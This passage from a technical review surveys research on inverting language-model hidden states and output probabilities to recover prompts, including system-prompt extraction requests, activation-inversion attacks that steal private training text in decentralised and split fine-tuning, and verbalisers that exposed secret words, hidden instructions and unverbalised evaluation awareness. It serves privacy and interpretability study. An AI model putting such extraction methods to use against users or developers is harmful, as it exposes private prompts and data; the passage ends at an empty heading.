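The gap in BLEU is 10.9 points here, compared with 2.2 when Zhang and colleagues gave the older method the whole next-token distribution. The two methods differ in too many ways to compare exactly, but tuning seems to affect what a model writes much more than it affects the information about the input in the model's full distribution.

Nazir and colleagues also recovered 30.2% of ordinary instructions from Llama 3 Instruct and 40.5% from Llama 2 Chat, using 16 steps. They suggest that Llama 3 was harder to invert because its safety and instruction training was more thorough. But the comparison includes no base model, Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, and its inverter trained for 50 epochs instead of 100.

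PILS scored only 7.7 and 10.8 BLEU on two sets of system messages, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first question. Nazir and colleagues again point to training that discourages disclosure. Unfamiliar text probably explains part of the difficulty, because further training the inverter on just 50 messages from each set raised its token F1 from 38.3 to 50.7 on one set and from 34.1 to 43.7 on the other, with no change to the target model.

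### Sharper peaks and standard openings

Tuning can greatly change a next-token distribution without making it less informative. A base model may continue a question in many ways, so it spreads its probability widely. A chat model is trained to answer, often with a stock phrase. In Nazir and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 Chat makes the same cheerful offer of help in response to a request for an email and a request to edit code. Refusals also tend to begin alike. Many different prompts may therefore share the same most likely first token, with a probability close to 1.

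Suppose that a chat model begins its reply with "Sure" 99% of the time for two prompts, one about email and one about Python. These probabilities are invented:

| Next token | Email prompt | Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Dear | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Python | 0.001 | 0.009 |

A sampled token gives almost no information about which prompt was used, because it is nearly always "Sure". But someone who sees all the probabilities can tell the prompts apart by comparing two unlikely tokens, since "Dear" is nine times as likely as "Python" after the first prompt and a ninth as likely after the second.

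The simplest kind of sharpening loses nothing at all in exact arithmetic. Dividing every logit by a number τ, called the temperature, makes the distribution more peaked when τ is below 1. In the notation used earlier, the difference between two log-probabilities becomes

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h / τ

An inverter that knows the temperature τ can multiply by it to recover the original differences between log-probabilities. Yet when Morris and colleagues raised or lowered the temperature of the base model's distributions from the usual τ = 1, reconstruction got worse. Since the change is reversible, the most likely cause is that the inverter had learned to invert distributions at the usual temperature. Rounding may also have contributed.

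The temperature test shows only that a sharper distribution can lower the score while the information stays the same. But tuning isn't a uniform change of temperature, and the inverters for Llama 2 Chat were trained on that model's own distributions, so they should have adjusted at least partly to its sharper peaks.

Removing the unlikely tokens makes reconstruction worse. In a small-scale test, Morris and colleagues trained inverters on only the most likely tokens and set the rest of the distribution to its minimum value. The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but BLEU was only 21.4, compared with 38.5 for the full distribution. With the top 10,000, it was 30.7. By the algebra given earlier, 10,000 log-probabilities should normally be more than enough to determine the final state, so the remaining shortfall is probably due to the inverter's difficulty in extracting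 the information from them in this form.

Skapars and colleagues measured the same thing without a trained inverter, using their search method, SODA. They tried to recover random inputs of up to three tokens from part of TinyStories-33M's next-token distribution.

| What the search could see | Inputs recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|
| The chosen next token, without its score | 0.7 |
| Scores of the top 10 tokens | 34.7 |
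| Scores of the top 100 tokens | 91.8 |
| Scores of all 50,257 tokens | 99.9 |

Most of the improvement came from tokens ranked 11th to 100th, which a user would rarely see in a reply. Neither experiment used a chat model, so we can only infer that the same holds after tuning. If it does, a stock opening hides the input from someone who reads only the reply, but not from someone with the full probabilities or the hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues' test with the quick brown fox also suggests this, since the last state varied with the earlier text even though the predicted word never changed.

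Sharpening could cause a loss of information when the output is rounded. If a service reported probabilities to three decimal places, a distribution with 99.9% on one token would have nearly all its other values rounded to zero. A flatter distribution from a base model would keep more of its smaller values.

### Where a chat template puts the last token

A chat model normally receives the user's text inside a template, with special markers where the user's turn begins and ends. Some templates add another marker to show that the assistant's reply comes next. The last token of the input therefore belongs to the template, so an inverter that reads the last-token state reads the state of a template token. In a base model, it would read the state of the last token of the user's text.

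The user's final word may be harder to recover from the last state of a chat model than from that of a base model without a template. In the base model, the last state starts out as the embedding of the user's final token, so some information about that token should be easy to find. In the chat model, it starts out as the embedding of a marker that is the same for every prompt, so all its information about the user's text has to arrive through attention from earlier positions.

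The template could also help an inverter. At the final marker, the chat model has processed the whole request and must begin its answer, so it may have learned to concentrate the main points in that hidden state. A base model at the end of a question only has to predict what usually comes next. Which effect is stronger has to be tested, and the result may differ for a prompt's topic and its exact wording.

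The template adds the same text around every prompt, so different prompts remain different inputs and the injectivity theorem still applies, even if the template affects readability.

Comparing a base model without a template to a chat model with one changes both the weights and the input. To separate these effects, researchers could run both models on the bare text and invert the state at the user's last word, then repeat the test with the template around the text for both. Both versions are necessary because text without the template is unusual input for the chat model. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Nazir and colleagues report such a test, so some of the gap they found may come from the template rather than tuning.

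### Earlier layers and safety tuning on its own

The last step in the argument treats next-token distributions as a substitute for hidden states. That works for the last token at the final layer but gives no direct evidence about earlier layers or other positions. Tuning might mainly change the late layers, where the next-word prediction takes its final form, and leave the input about as recoverable from the middle layers as before. It might also make the input easier to recover from the middle layers, if following instructions requires a clearer representation of what the user wants.

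A limited search found no published study that used the same inverter design on the intermediate hidden states of a base model and its tuned version. Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) inverted only the final layer of GPT-2, a base model. Zhao and colleagues come closest, because Rep2Text inverted the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and AVPO inverted the instruction-tuned version. But the two inverters differ in design, training texts and scoring, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of tuning.

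Dong and colleagues recovered a long medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which shows that a tuned model's intermediate states can keep a great deal of the input. But they had the states of all positions, so we can infer little from their result about how much of the input a tuned model keeps in the last position's state.

None of these works compares models that differ only in safety tuning, so they can't show that safety tuning caused even the large gap on the Anthropic prompts. That gap may come from learning either to refuse or to hold a conversation, since a base model would be more likely to repeat a harmful question than to answer it.

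## How far fine-tuning moves hidden states, and whether an old inverter still works

Someone who has trained an inverter on a base model may want to use it on a tuned version whose weights they don't have. The inverter's score then depends on representation drift, meaning how far tuning has moved the hidden states. Drift and information loss can each occur without the other.

### Drift without loss, and loss without much drift

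Suppose that tuning multiplies every hidden state h at some layer by the same invertible matrix A. The tuned model's state is then

h′ = Ah

If fine-tuning turns each hidden state h into h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, then multiplying h′ by A⁻¹ gives h back, so h′ determines the input exactly as well as h did. For example, suppose states have only two entries, and a prompt about cats gives (1, 0) while a prompt about dogs gives (0, 1). If A swaps the entries, an inverter trained before tuning will mistake every cat prompt for a dog prompt and vice versa. A new inverter trained on the swapped states can be right every time. If it begins with a trainable linear layer, that layer can absorb A⁻¹, so the new inverter doesn't need to be larger.

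The one-step inverter of Nazir and colleagues works on states transformed in this way. Its inputs are differences between log-probabilities, which equal the final hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix that the inverter isn't given. Choosing different tokens would change the matrix, and the same inverter would probably fail until retrained.

Tuning could also do the reverse, moving states only slightly but making their prompts impossible to tell apart reliably. Suppose two prompts give the states (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), and rounding or deliberate noise shifts each entry by about 0.1. If tuning shrinks the second entries to 0.01 and −0.01, neither state moves far. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.999 between each state and its earlier version. But the two states are then only 0.02 apart, much less than the noise, so no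 inverter can reliably tell which prompt produced which state. Dividing an entry by 50 is also invertible, so the guarantee in the first example holds only when there is no noise.

Separating drift in the hidden states from loss of information takes two inverters, the old one and a new one trained on the fine-tuned model's states. The old inverter's score on those states shows how well it still works, and the new one's score shows how much text can still be recovered. If the new inverter does about as well as the old one did on the original model, any drop in the old one's score comes from drift.

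A hidden state depends only on the token embeddings and the layers up to its own, so fine-tuning only later layers causes no drift in it. If a developer changes only layers 20 to 32, the states after the first 19 layers stay identical for the same input, including any chat template, and an old inverter works on them as before.

### What limits drift during training

Preference training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model's outputs near those of a reference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically maximise

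E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is the tuned model's reply, r is the reward model's score, and π and π_ref are the tuned and reference models' distributions over replies. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over replies from the tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If tuning has doubled a reply's probability, that reply contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. With β at 0.1, this subtracts 0.069 from the reward. Direct preference optimisation trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, and its loss includes a similar comparison with a reference model.

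The reference is usually the model after supervised instruction tuning, so the penalty doesn't directly keep the chat model close to the base model. Supervised tuning normally has no such penalty.

Small learning rates also limit drift. With the Adam optimiser, a single step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00005, even a thousand steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.05. Small changes to billions of weights can still add up to a large change in the hidden states, especially after many layers.

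Developers can also restrict tuning to low-rank updates. LoRA, the method used to train AVPO's decoder, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A has equally few rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. The update can change the matrix's output in at most eight directions, but the rank doesn't limit how far the output moves in those directions, and later layers can spread the change into others.

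### Why similar outputs don't guarantee similar states

None of the formulas above compares hidden states. In a model that uses RMSNorm, one can change every state without changing any output by applying a rotation Q to all the token embeddings and adjusting the weights to match. The matrices that read from the states, including the unembedding matrix, are changed to undo Q first, and those that write to the states are changed to apply Q to their results. RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because a rotation preserves a vector's length and the learned scaling factors can move into the next matrix.

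Every next-token distribution stays the same, so the KL penalty is zero, but the old inverter now receives rotated states that it may be unable to decode. Ordinary tuning is unlikely to produce such a rotation, since nothing in the training objective favors it, though the KL penalty doesn't prevent it.

Even at the final layer, where the distribution almost determines the state, the state can change somewhat while the KL divergence stays small. The divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, and the synonym test by Morris and colleagues suggested that the probabilities of these tokens carry information about distant words. Tuning could therefore disturb some of that information while barely increasing the penalty.

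### Using base-model dictionaries on chat models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give indirect evidence of how far chat tuning moves hidden states. An SAE approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these vectors latents and hope that each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. To test an SAE, they replace the model's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

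A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model should fail on a chat model if tuning has rotated the states arbitrarily. *Gemma Scope* (2024) compared SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on its instruction-tuned version, using 1,024 replies generated by the tuned model. The base SAEs increased prediction loss only slightly more than the SAEs trained on the tuned states. The paper suggests that tuning mostly changes the weight of features the base model already has, and adds some chat-specific features that have less effect on next-token prediction.

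*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a similar result for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where base-model SAEs raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. The difference is under 3%, but the test used web text (409,000 tokens), so it shows little about how the chat model represents a conversation. The increase was also large on both models, and an SAE that discards this much detail might not reveal small differences between their hidden states.

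The deepest layer may be an exception. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model transferred well to the tuned model at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, they did noticeably worse than SAEs trained on the tuned model. This pattern would fit the idea that tuning mainly changes how a model turns its internal states into words, though it may not hold for ordinary left-to-right models.

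Researchers reuse SAEs trained on base models to study tuned versions, sometimes after further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and applied it directly to tuned versions. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also started with an SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model, but then trained it further on ChatGPT-4o's hidden states from chat conversations.

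An SAE reconstructs the hidden state rather than the text, so these results don't directly predict an inverter's score. They do make it unlikely that fine-tuning completely rearranges the states, at least outside the deepest layers.

### Comparing both models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder learns a dictionary for two models at once. It reads both models' states for the same text and calculates one set of activations, fⱼ, which say how strongly each latent is present. Each latent has two vectors, one for each model, so the reconstructions are

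base state ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat state ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

If a latent's base vector is close to zero, the crosscoder uses that latent only for the chat model. Earlier researchers assumed these "chat-only" latents represented concepts that tuning had created.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this interpretation on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The usual training method, which penalises the lengths of the vectors, produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which were artefacts. Sometimes the penalty had shrunk a useful base vector to zero. In other cases, the base model had the same concept, but the crosscoder represented it with other latents.

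To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each latent's chat vector and found the multiplier β that best explained the base model's states:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ(chat) − base state‖²

They calculated β(chat) in the same way and divided the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both. They applied the same test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its errors to find out which of the two problems had occurred. A second training method, which keeps only the strongest latents and doesn't penalise vector length, largely avoided both problems. Most of its chat-only latents really were specific to the chat model, including several for different kinds of refusal.

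So the first method made tuning look more disruptive than it was, although some of the change was real. To measure how that change affected behavior, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's layer-13 states into the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the resulting next-token distributions with the chat model's own on 512 conversations. They left out the first token of each reply. Adding the chat version of all the latents removed 59% of the KL divergence over the rest of the reply and 78% over the next nine tokens alone. The remaining divergence came from differences that the crosscoder had not captured.

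Much of the change was at the chat template's marker tokens, where about 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active. In another test, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's states only at these tokens and the base model's states everywhere else. This gave a KL divergence of 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, and worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents at every position.

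In a chat model, the last token is often one of these markers. An inverter that reads only the last token, and was trained on ordinary text in the base model, might therefore be reading the position where the states have drifted most. An inverter that reads the user's own words, one position at a time, might encounter much less drift. These are predictions, because Minder and colleagues did not invert the states.

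They also found that the chat model's hidden states had larger norms than the base model's. Multiplying every state by the same factor would be the simplest case of the invertible matrix, and an attacker could correct it by rescaling. Real drift is more complicated, but rescaling may correct part of it.

Their experiments covered only the middle layers of small models. Earlier studies they review often found that tuning changes the upper layers most and leaves the lower ones largely intact. Even a modest change can reveal information about the tuning, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) indicates.

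### From Llama 2 7B to its larger siblings

Morris and colleagues trained one inverter on Llama 2 7B and another on its chat version, then applied them without further training to the 13B and 70B models. The table shows token F1, multiplied by 100.

| Inverter trained on | Tested on | Instructions | Code | Anthropic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 7B base | 77.7 | 76.3 | 56.2 |
| 7B base | 13B base | 54.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
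| 7B base | 70B base | 53.0 | 52.1 | 44.8 |
| 7B chat | 7B chat | 75.8 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| 7B chat | 13B chat | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| 7B chat | 70B chat | 43.1 | 36.5 | 32.2 |

Transferring the inverters to other models reduced reconstruction quality by much more than the difference between the two 7B models. The drop was about as large at 13B as at 70B, which suggests that it came from using a different model rather than a much larger one.

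Developers pretrained each size separately, so the larger models aren't tuned versions of the 7B model. Their hidden states also differ in width, so an inverter built for the 7B model's couldn't accept the larger models' without an extra conversion. The transfer was possible only because all the models give probabilities for the same 32,000 tokens.

The chat inverter lost between 8 and 16 points more than the base inverter, depending on the prompts and the model size. If the published errors are independent, this extra loss is between 2 and 5 standard errors.

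Separate tuning is a plausible cause. The base models learn to predict similar text, so they should assign similar probabilities even to many unlikely tokens. Each chat model is then preference-trained separately, which can leave the models with different stock openings and different probabilities for everything else. The reference-model penalty keeps each chat model near its own starting point, but it doesn't keep the 7B and 13B chat models near each other.

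But the inverters may have differed too. Judging by its score of 75.8 on the 7B model, the chat inverter was the variant optimised for Llama 2 Chat, which may have made it more dependent on peculiarities of the 7B chat model.

Results from Nazir and colleagues support this possibility. They trained their inverter on 16 generation steps of Llama 2 7B Chat. Its score on instructions fell from 84.2 for that model to 47.4 for the 13B model, a drop of 36.8 points, compared with 32.2 for the older inverter. On the Anthropic prompts, it scored 23.8 for the 13B model, below the older inverter's 32.5. Nazir and colleagues suspect that their inverter had learned features specific to the 7B model.

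Nazir and colleagues also applied their inverter to Mistral 7B Instruct, which has a different vocabulary. They took the log-probabilities of the tokens that both vocabularies share, then used least squares to find a Llama hidden state that would produce similar values. From this state they calculated the input that their inverter expected. Access to detailed probabilities had given the inverter a great advantage on the original model, but on Mistral it scored only 37.7 on instructions, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt, which reads only the text of replies.

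A more direct test would be to run the 7B base inverter on the 7B chat model, and the chat inverter on the base model. The two models share an architecture and a starting point, so model size wouldn't affect the comparison. Morris and colleagues don't report this test, so their results are compatible with separate tuning as the main cause but can't show how much it contributes.

### Stealing text from a model during training

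In decentralised training, several computers each hold a few of a model's layers and pass hidden states from one to the next. A participant can save these states and try to recover the private training text, but the hidden states drift because the model is still being trained.

Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, built an activation inversion attack for this setting. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's current weights but can download the public model from which training started. The attack has three steps:

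1. Run public text from Wikipedia through the frozen original model and save the hidden states.
2. Train an inverter to turn these states back into the text.
3. Apply the inverter to the states that pass through the attacker's computer during the real training.

They divided each model among six computers and made the third one the attacker. The inverter received a state for every position and had 12 layers of the same architecture as the victim model. To make drift as large as possible, they trained the victim on its private data for five epochs, until it overfitted.

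The table gives the inverter's ROUGE-L scores on four kinds of private text, then the percentages of email addresses and phone numbers it recovered exactly, ignoring spaces and special characters. The personal details were synthetic.

| Victim | Personal details | Web text | Scientific papers | The Pile | Emails | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 55% | 25% |
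| Bloom-7B1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 62% | 42% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 42% | 16% |

An inverter trained only on the original model could therefore reconstruct most of the text that the model processed as fine-tuning changed it. It recovered at least 95% of birthdays but no more than 22% of Bitcoin addresses, which are long strings of random characters that must be recovered without error.

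Dai and colleagues also measured the drift by running the same text through GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8B before and after tuning and comparing the states at each layer. Cosine similarity was close to 1 in the early layers and stayed above 0.5 in the later ones. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because the states of unrelated texts can also be similar if they share a large common component. A comparison with unrelated texts would show how much of the similarity comes from the input.

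The attack worked less well on states from deeper in the model, where drift was greater. Drift may be part of the reason, but deeper states can also be harder to invert in a model that hasn't changed. Dai and colleagues could separate these explanations by applying the inverter to the same private texts and layers in the original model. They don't report that test, so the differences between datasets could also come from the change of text.

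Results depended heavily on the inverter's architecture. For LLaMA3-8B, six-layer inverters with the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 architectures all did well on the original model's Wikipedia states, with perplexities of 1.85, 2.60 and 2.89 (1 would be perfect prediction). On the personal details from the tuned model, perplexity rose to 12.6 for the Llama inverter, but to 2,016 for Mistral and 1,810 for Qwen2.5. Good performance before tuning is therefore weak evidence that an inverter will still work on a tuned model with new text.

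### Old inverters in split fine-tuning

Split fine-tuning creates a similar opportunity because a customer keeps the first and last layers of a model and sends hidden states to a server that runs the middle ones. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training an inverter on a stand-in for the customer's model as the typical learning-based attack.

In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) assume that fine-tuning leaves the hidden states "not too far" from those of the original model. Their main tests use Llama-2-chat-7B. The customer holds the first six blocks, and the server has the original weights but not the customer's updates. The inverter is a small recurrent network trained on the original model's hidden states.

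To test their assumption, they first tuned the customer's layers on programming instructions for up to 24,000 steps, then attacked the model while it was learning from questions about everyday physical tasks. They also used an inverter trained on Llama-2-chat-7B to attack Vicuna-v1.5-7B, another chat model based on Llama 2. Scores are ROUGE-L, multiplied by 100.

| Earlier tuning | Old inverter alone | Old inverter plus search | Norm of LoRA weights |
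|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 82.9 | 19.6 |
| 4,800 steps | 78.0 | 79.3 | 26.3 |
| 9,600 steps | 81.2 | 81.2 | 28.2 |
| 14,400 steps | 81.1 | 79.4 | 29.9 |
| 19,200 steps | 82.4 | 80.1 | 31.4 |
| 24,000 steps | 82.6 | 80.2 | 32.9 |
| Vicuna | 82.3 | 95.7 | – |

The old inverter's scores vary by about two points between runs and don't decline as tuning continues. An inverter trained on Meta's chat model worked just as well on Vicuna, a chat model whose developers started from the base version of Llama 2 and tuned it differently.

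The search starts from the inverter's reconstruction and adjusts the input embeddings until the original model's state points in nearly the same direction as the observed one. It then chooses the nearest tokens. Chen and colleagues thus avoid the strict matching test that could make SipIt reject the correct token after modest drift. (Their strongest attack also uses the gradients that the customer sends back, which an attacker with only hidden states wouldn't have.)

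The growing norm of the LoRA weights is a poor measure of drift. LoRA normally starts with one random matrix and one filled with zeros, so the weights can have a large norm before they change the model. The random matrix may account for most of the starting norm of 19.6.

Changing the text affected scores much more than any amount of tuning did. On programming instructions, an inverter trained on the same dataset scored 95.8, while inverters trained on six other datasets scored between 55.2 and 67.5. So when an old inverter does badly on a tuned model, the errors may be due more to unfamiliar text than to drift in the hidden states.

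Chen and colleagues also got their result under favorable conditions. They attacked an early layer, where tuning usually changes the states least, and their inverter had a separate state for every token. Dai and colleagues attacked deeper in the model but also used the states from all positions. An old inverter could have much more trouble with a single last-token state from a late layer.

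## What the results imply for inverting aligned models

Someone who wants to learn a chatbot's hidden prompt can ask for it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues compared this approach with their trained inverter on Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They collected 20 requests that press a model to repeat earlier text and compared the replies with the hidden prompts. The table shows BLEU scores for the average request and for the best one, which they picked after seeing the test results.

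| Hidden prompts | Base, average request | Base, best request | Chat, average request | Chat, best request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14.0 | 54.4 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| Code | 29.3 | 73.0 | 6.1 | 14.2 |
| Anthropic | 25.7 | 77.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

On the instructions, the best request recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly from the base model and none from the chat model. Once optimised for Llama 2 Chat, the inverter did about equally well on both models. Even without that optimisation, it scored 51.7 on the chat model, more than three times the best request's score. On the Anthropic prompts, the best request scored 53 points higher than the inverter on the base model but 23 points lower on the chat model.

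Tuning alone may not explain the contrast between the base and chat models, because Morris and colleagues also prompted them differently. They added each request to the end of the base model's hidden prompt, but put the chat model's hidden prompt in a system message with an instruction not to divulge it. The chat scores therefore reflect both the tuning and that instruction.

Even a reply that doesn't repeat the prompt can reveal much of it. Morris and colleagues trained another inverter on the text of Llama 2 Chat's replies, without probabilities. It recovered no instructions exactly, but its BLEU score was 25.6, well above the 14.9 from the best request for the prompt.

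### Why a refusal doesn't hide the request

Supervised tuning and the preference-training formulas given earlier score only the text of replies and its probabilities, not the hidden states. Ordinary alignment training therefore doesn't directly reward a model for making its input harder to reconstruct from those states.

Refusing also requires information about the request, because a model that refuses to write malware but helps with ordinary code must distinguish the two. This doesn't require the exact wording, so tuning could still make the wording harder to recover as a side effect.

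Nor does this prove that no training could hide the input. A developer could train an inverter alongside the model and adjust the model to minimise

L_task − λ L_inverter

where L_task is the usual training loss, L_inverter is the inverter's log-loss on the input text, and λ sets how much hiding the input counts. The model's loss would then fall whenever the inverter did worse. Even if the states still determined the prompt in exact arithmetic, a little noise might then be enough to hide it.

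Such training might not stop a different inverter from succeeding where the first one failed. The model also needs some information about the input to do its job. For example, it can't name the capital of Uzbekistan without information about Uzbekistan. The experiments on Llama 2 Chat didn't include such training, so they don't show how well it would work.

A refusal can't remove anything from a prompt's hidden states, because the model computes them before it writes the first word of its reply. If a partner company's server runs the later layers, it receives the states of refused requests as well as answered ones. A log that keeps these states may still contain the request, even if its only text is "request refused". Since Dong and colleagues could read most of a long prompt from such states, companies should protect shared hidden states as carefully as the text itself.

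### Harmful requests and clinical summaries

An auditor who has only a model's hidden states may want to know what a user asked the model to do. Zhao and colleagues tested AVPO on unfamiliar text using single states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and these tests are directly relevant here.

AVPO is one of several verbalisers, systems that put the content of hidden states into words. The three question-answering systems in the comparison were UAV, LatentQA and Activation Oracles. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the last of these. Zhao and colleagues retrained all three on their own data.

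The harmful requests averaged 16 tokens and came from five public safety benchmarks, with 25 requests in each of ten categories, such as fraud and malware. The clinical summaries came from notes about ten fictitious patients. In the table, the name columns are percentages of summaries, and the other columns are average grades from GPT-4.1-mini on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | User's intent | Harm category | Correct name | Invented name | Main complaint | Other finding |
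|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 0.66 | 0.59 | 8% | 87% | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1% | 99% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| LatentQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 9% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0% | 6% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.77 | 0.78 | 3% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| No text given | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Original text given | 0.99 | 0.85 | 100% | 0% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

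The 0.77 for intent is an average grade, not the share of requests that AVPO recovered. The grading could also be generous. One user wanted an anonymous letter telling a colleague that their interracial marriage was disgusting. From AVPO's reconstruction, the question-answering model described the request as a racist remark against a racially mixed couple. This description earned full marks, although it left out the letter, the colleague and the anonymity.

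The scores still show that a single hidden state of a safety-tuned model can encode the general purpose of a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the base model or report whether Llama would have refused these requests, so the experiment can't measure the effect of refusal training.

The clinical results show the danger of relying on details in reconstructed text. When UAV gave a patient's name, it was right about 8% of the time. After preference training, AVPO gave a name in only a few cases and was right in about 23% of them. For a 17-year-old with chest pain, all three question-answering systems invented a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner that the summary never mentioned. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AVPO differs from these systems because it was trained to reconstruct text, while they were trained to answer questions.

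### What verbalisers have read from chat models

Activation Oracles and similar systems have also recovered information that isn't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four chat models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5, to answer questions about hidden states. About a million training examples covered system prompts, yes-or-no classification and predicting the text before or after a given state. To insert a state v into the oracle, they add it to the oracle's own state h at a placeholder token:

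h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length removes the effect of any uniform change in the length of the target's states. Karvonen and colleagues then applied each oracle, without retraining, to fine-tuned versions of the model it had been trained to read.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed secret instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The prompt contained those instructions in base64, a standard encoding, so anyone who recovered the prompt could have decoded them.

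Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbaliser without question-and-answer data. One copy of the target model writes a description z of a hidden state h. A second copy, cut off at the layer h came from, turns the description back into a vector AR(z). Training minimises the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖², so a good description must preserve enough information to rebuild h. Both copies first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input text, because untrained copies produced nonsense.

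Researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

In a simulated blackmail test, the model did not blackmail an engineer and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a constructed scenario. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this unverbalised evaluation awareness. Their measure flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

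The output of NLAs also contains many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the output named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they check with other methods.

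### Whether the descriptions add anything to the prompt

An auditor often has the prompt already, so a verbaliser helps only if it provides more than the prompt does. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* that common tests don't show that verbalisers do this. They use "privileged information" to mean knowledge that one can get only by inspecting a model's internals.

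Their first experiment used questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The verbalisers received hidden states, while the control, an ordinary copy of the same model, received the input text. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the control averaged 64%, the same as a verbaliser trained with the LatentQA method. Patchscopes, which inserts states into an untrained copy of the model, averaged 38%. On Ministral-8B-Instruct, the control scored 68%, compared with 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes.

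Li and colleagues next trained inverters on 8.8 million web passages and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary model, which answered the same questions. With layer-15 states from all positions, this two-step method also averaged 64%. With a single state, it averaged about 30% using the better inverter, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had one attempt at each question for every layer where they could insert the state, and a correct answer in any attempt counted.

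Li and colleagues' third experiment tested whether a verbaliser could report facts that only the target model had learned. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of invented people, giving each person a country, a favorite food and four other attributes. When the attributes matched stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA verbaliser identified the country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes, most scores fell close to zero. The answers then matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, which suggests that the verbaliser was guessing from its own knowledge.

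With made-up attributes, both verbalisers scored zero. In a larger version of this test, a LatentQA verbaliser scored zero even after learning the made-up facts itself. A linear probe (a simple classifier) trained on the target's hidden states reached 25%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The states therefore contained some of the information that the verbaliser did not recover.

A correct description can thus come from reconstructing the prompt or from the decoder's own knowledge, and in either case it may reveal nothing about how the target model processed the prompt. Reconstruction is hard to rule out because, according to the injectivity results, the hidden states almost always determine the prompt.

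### Replies to the objection

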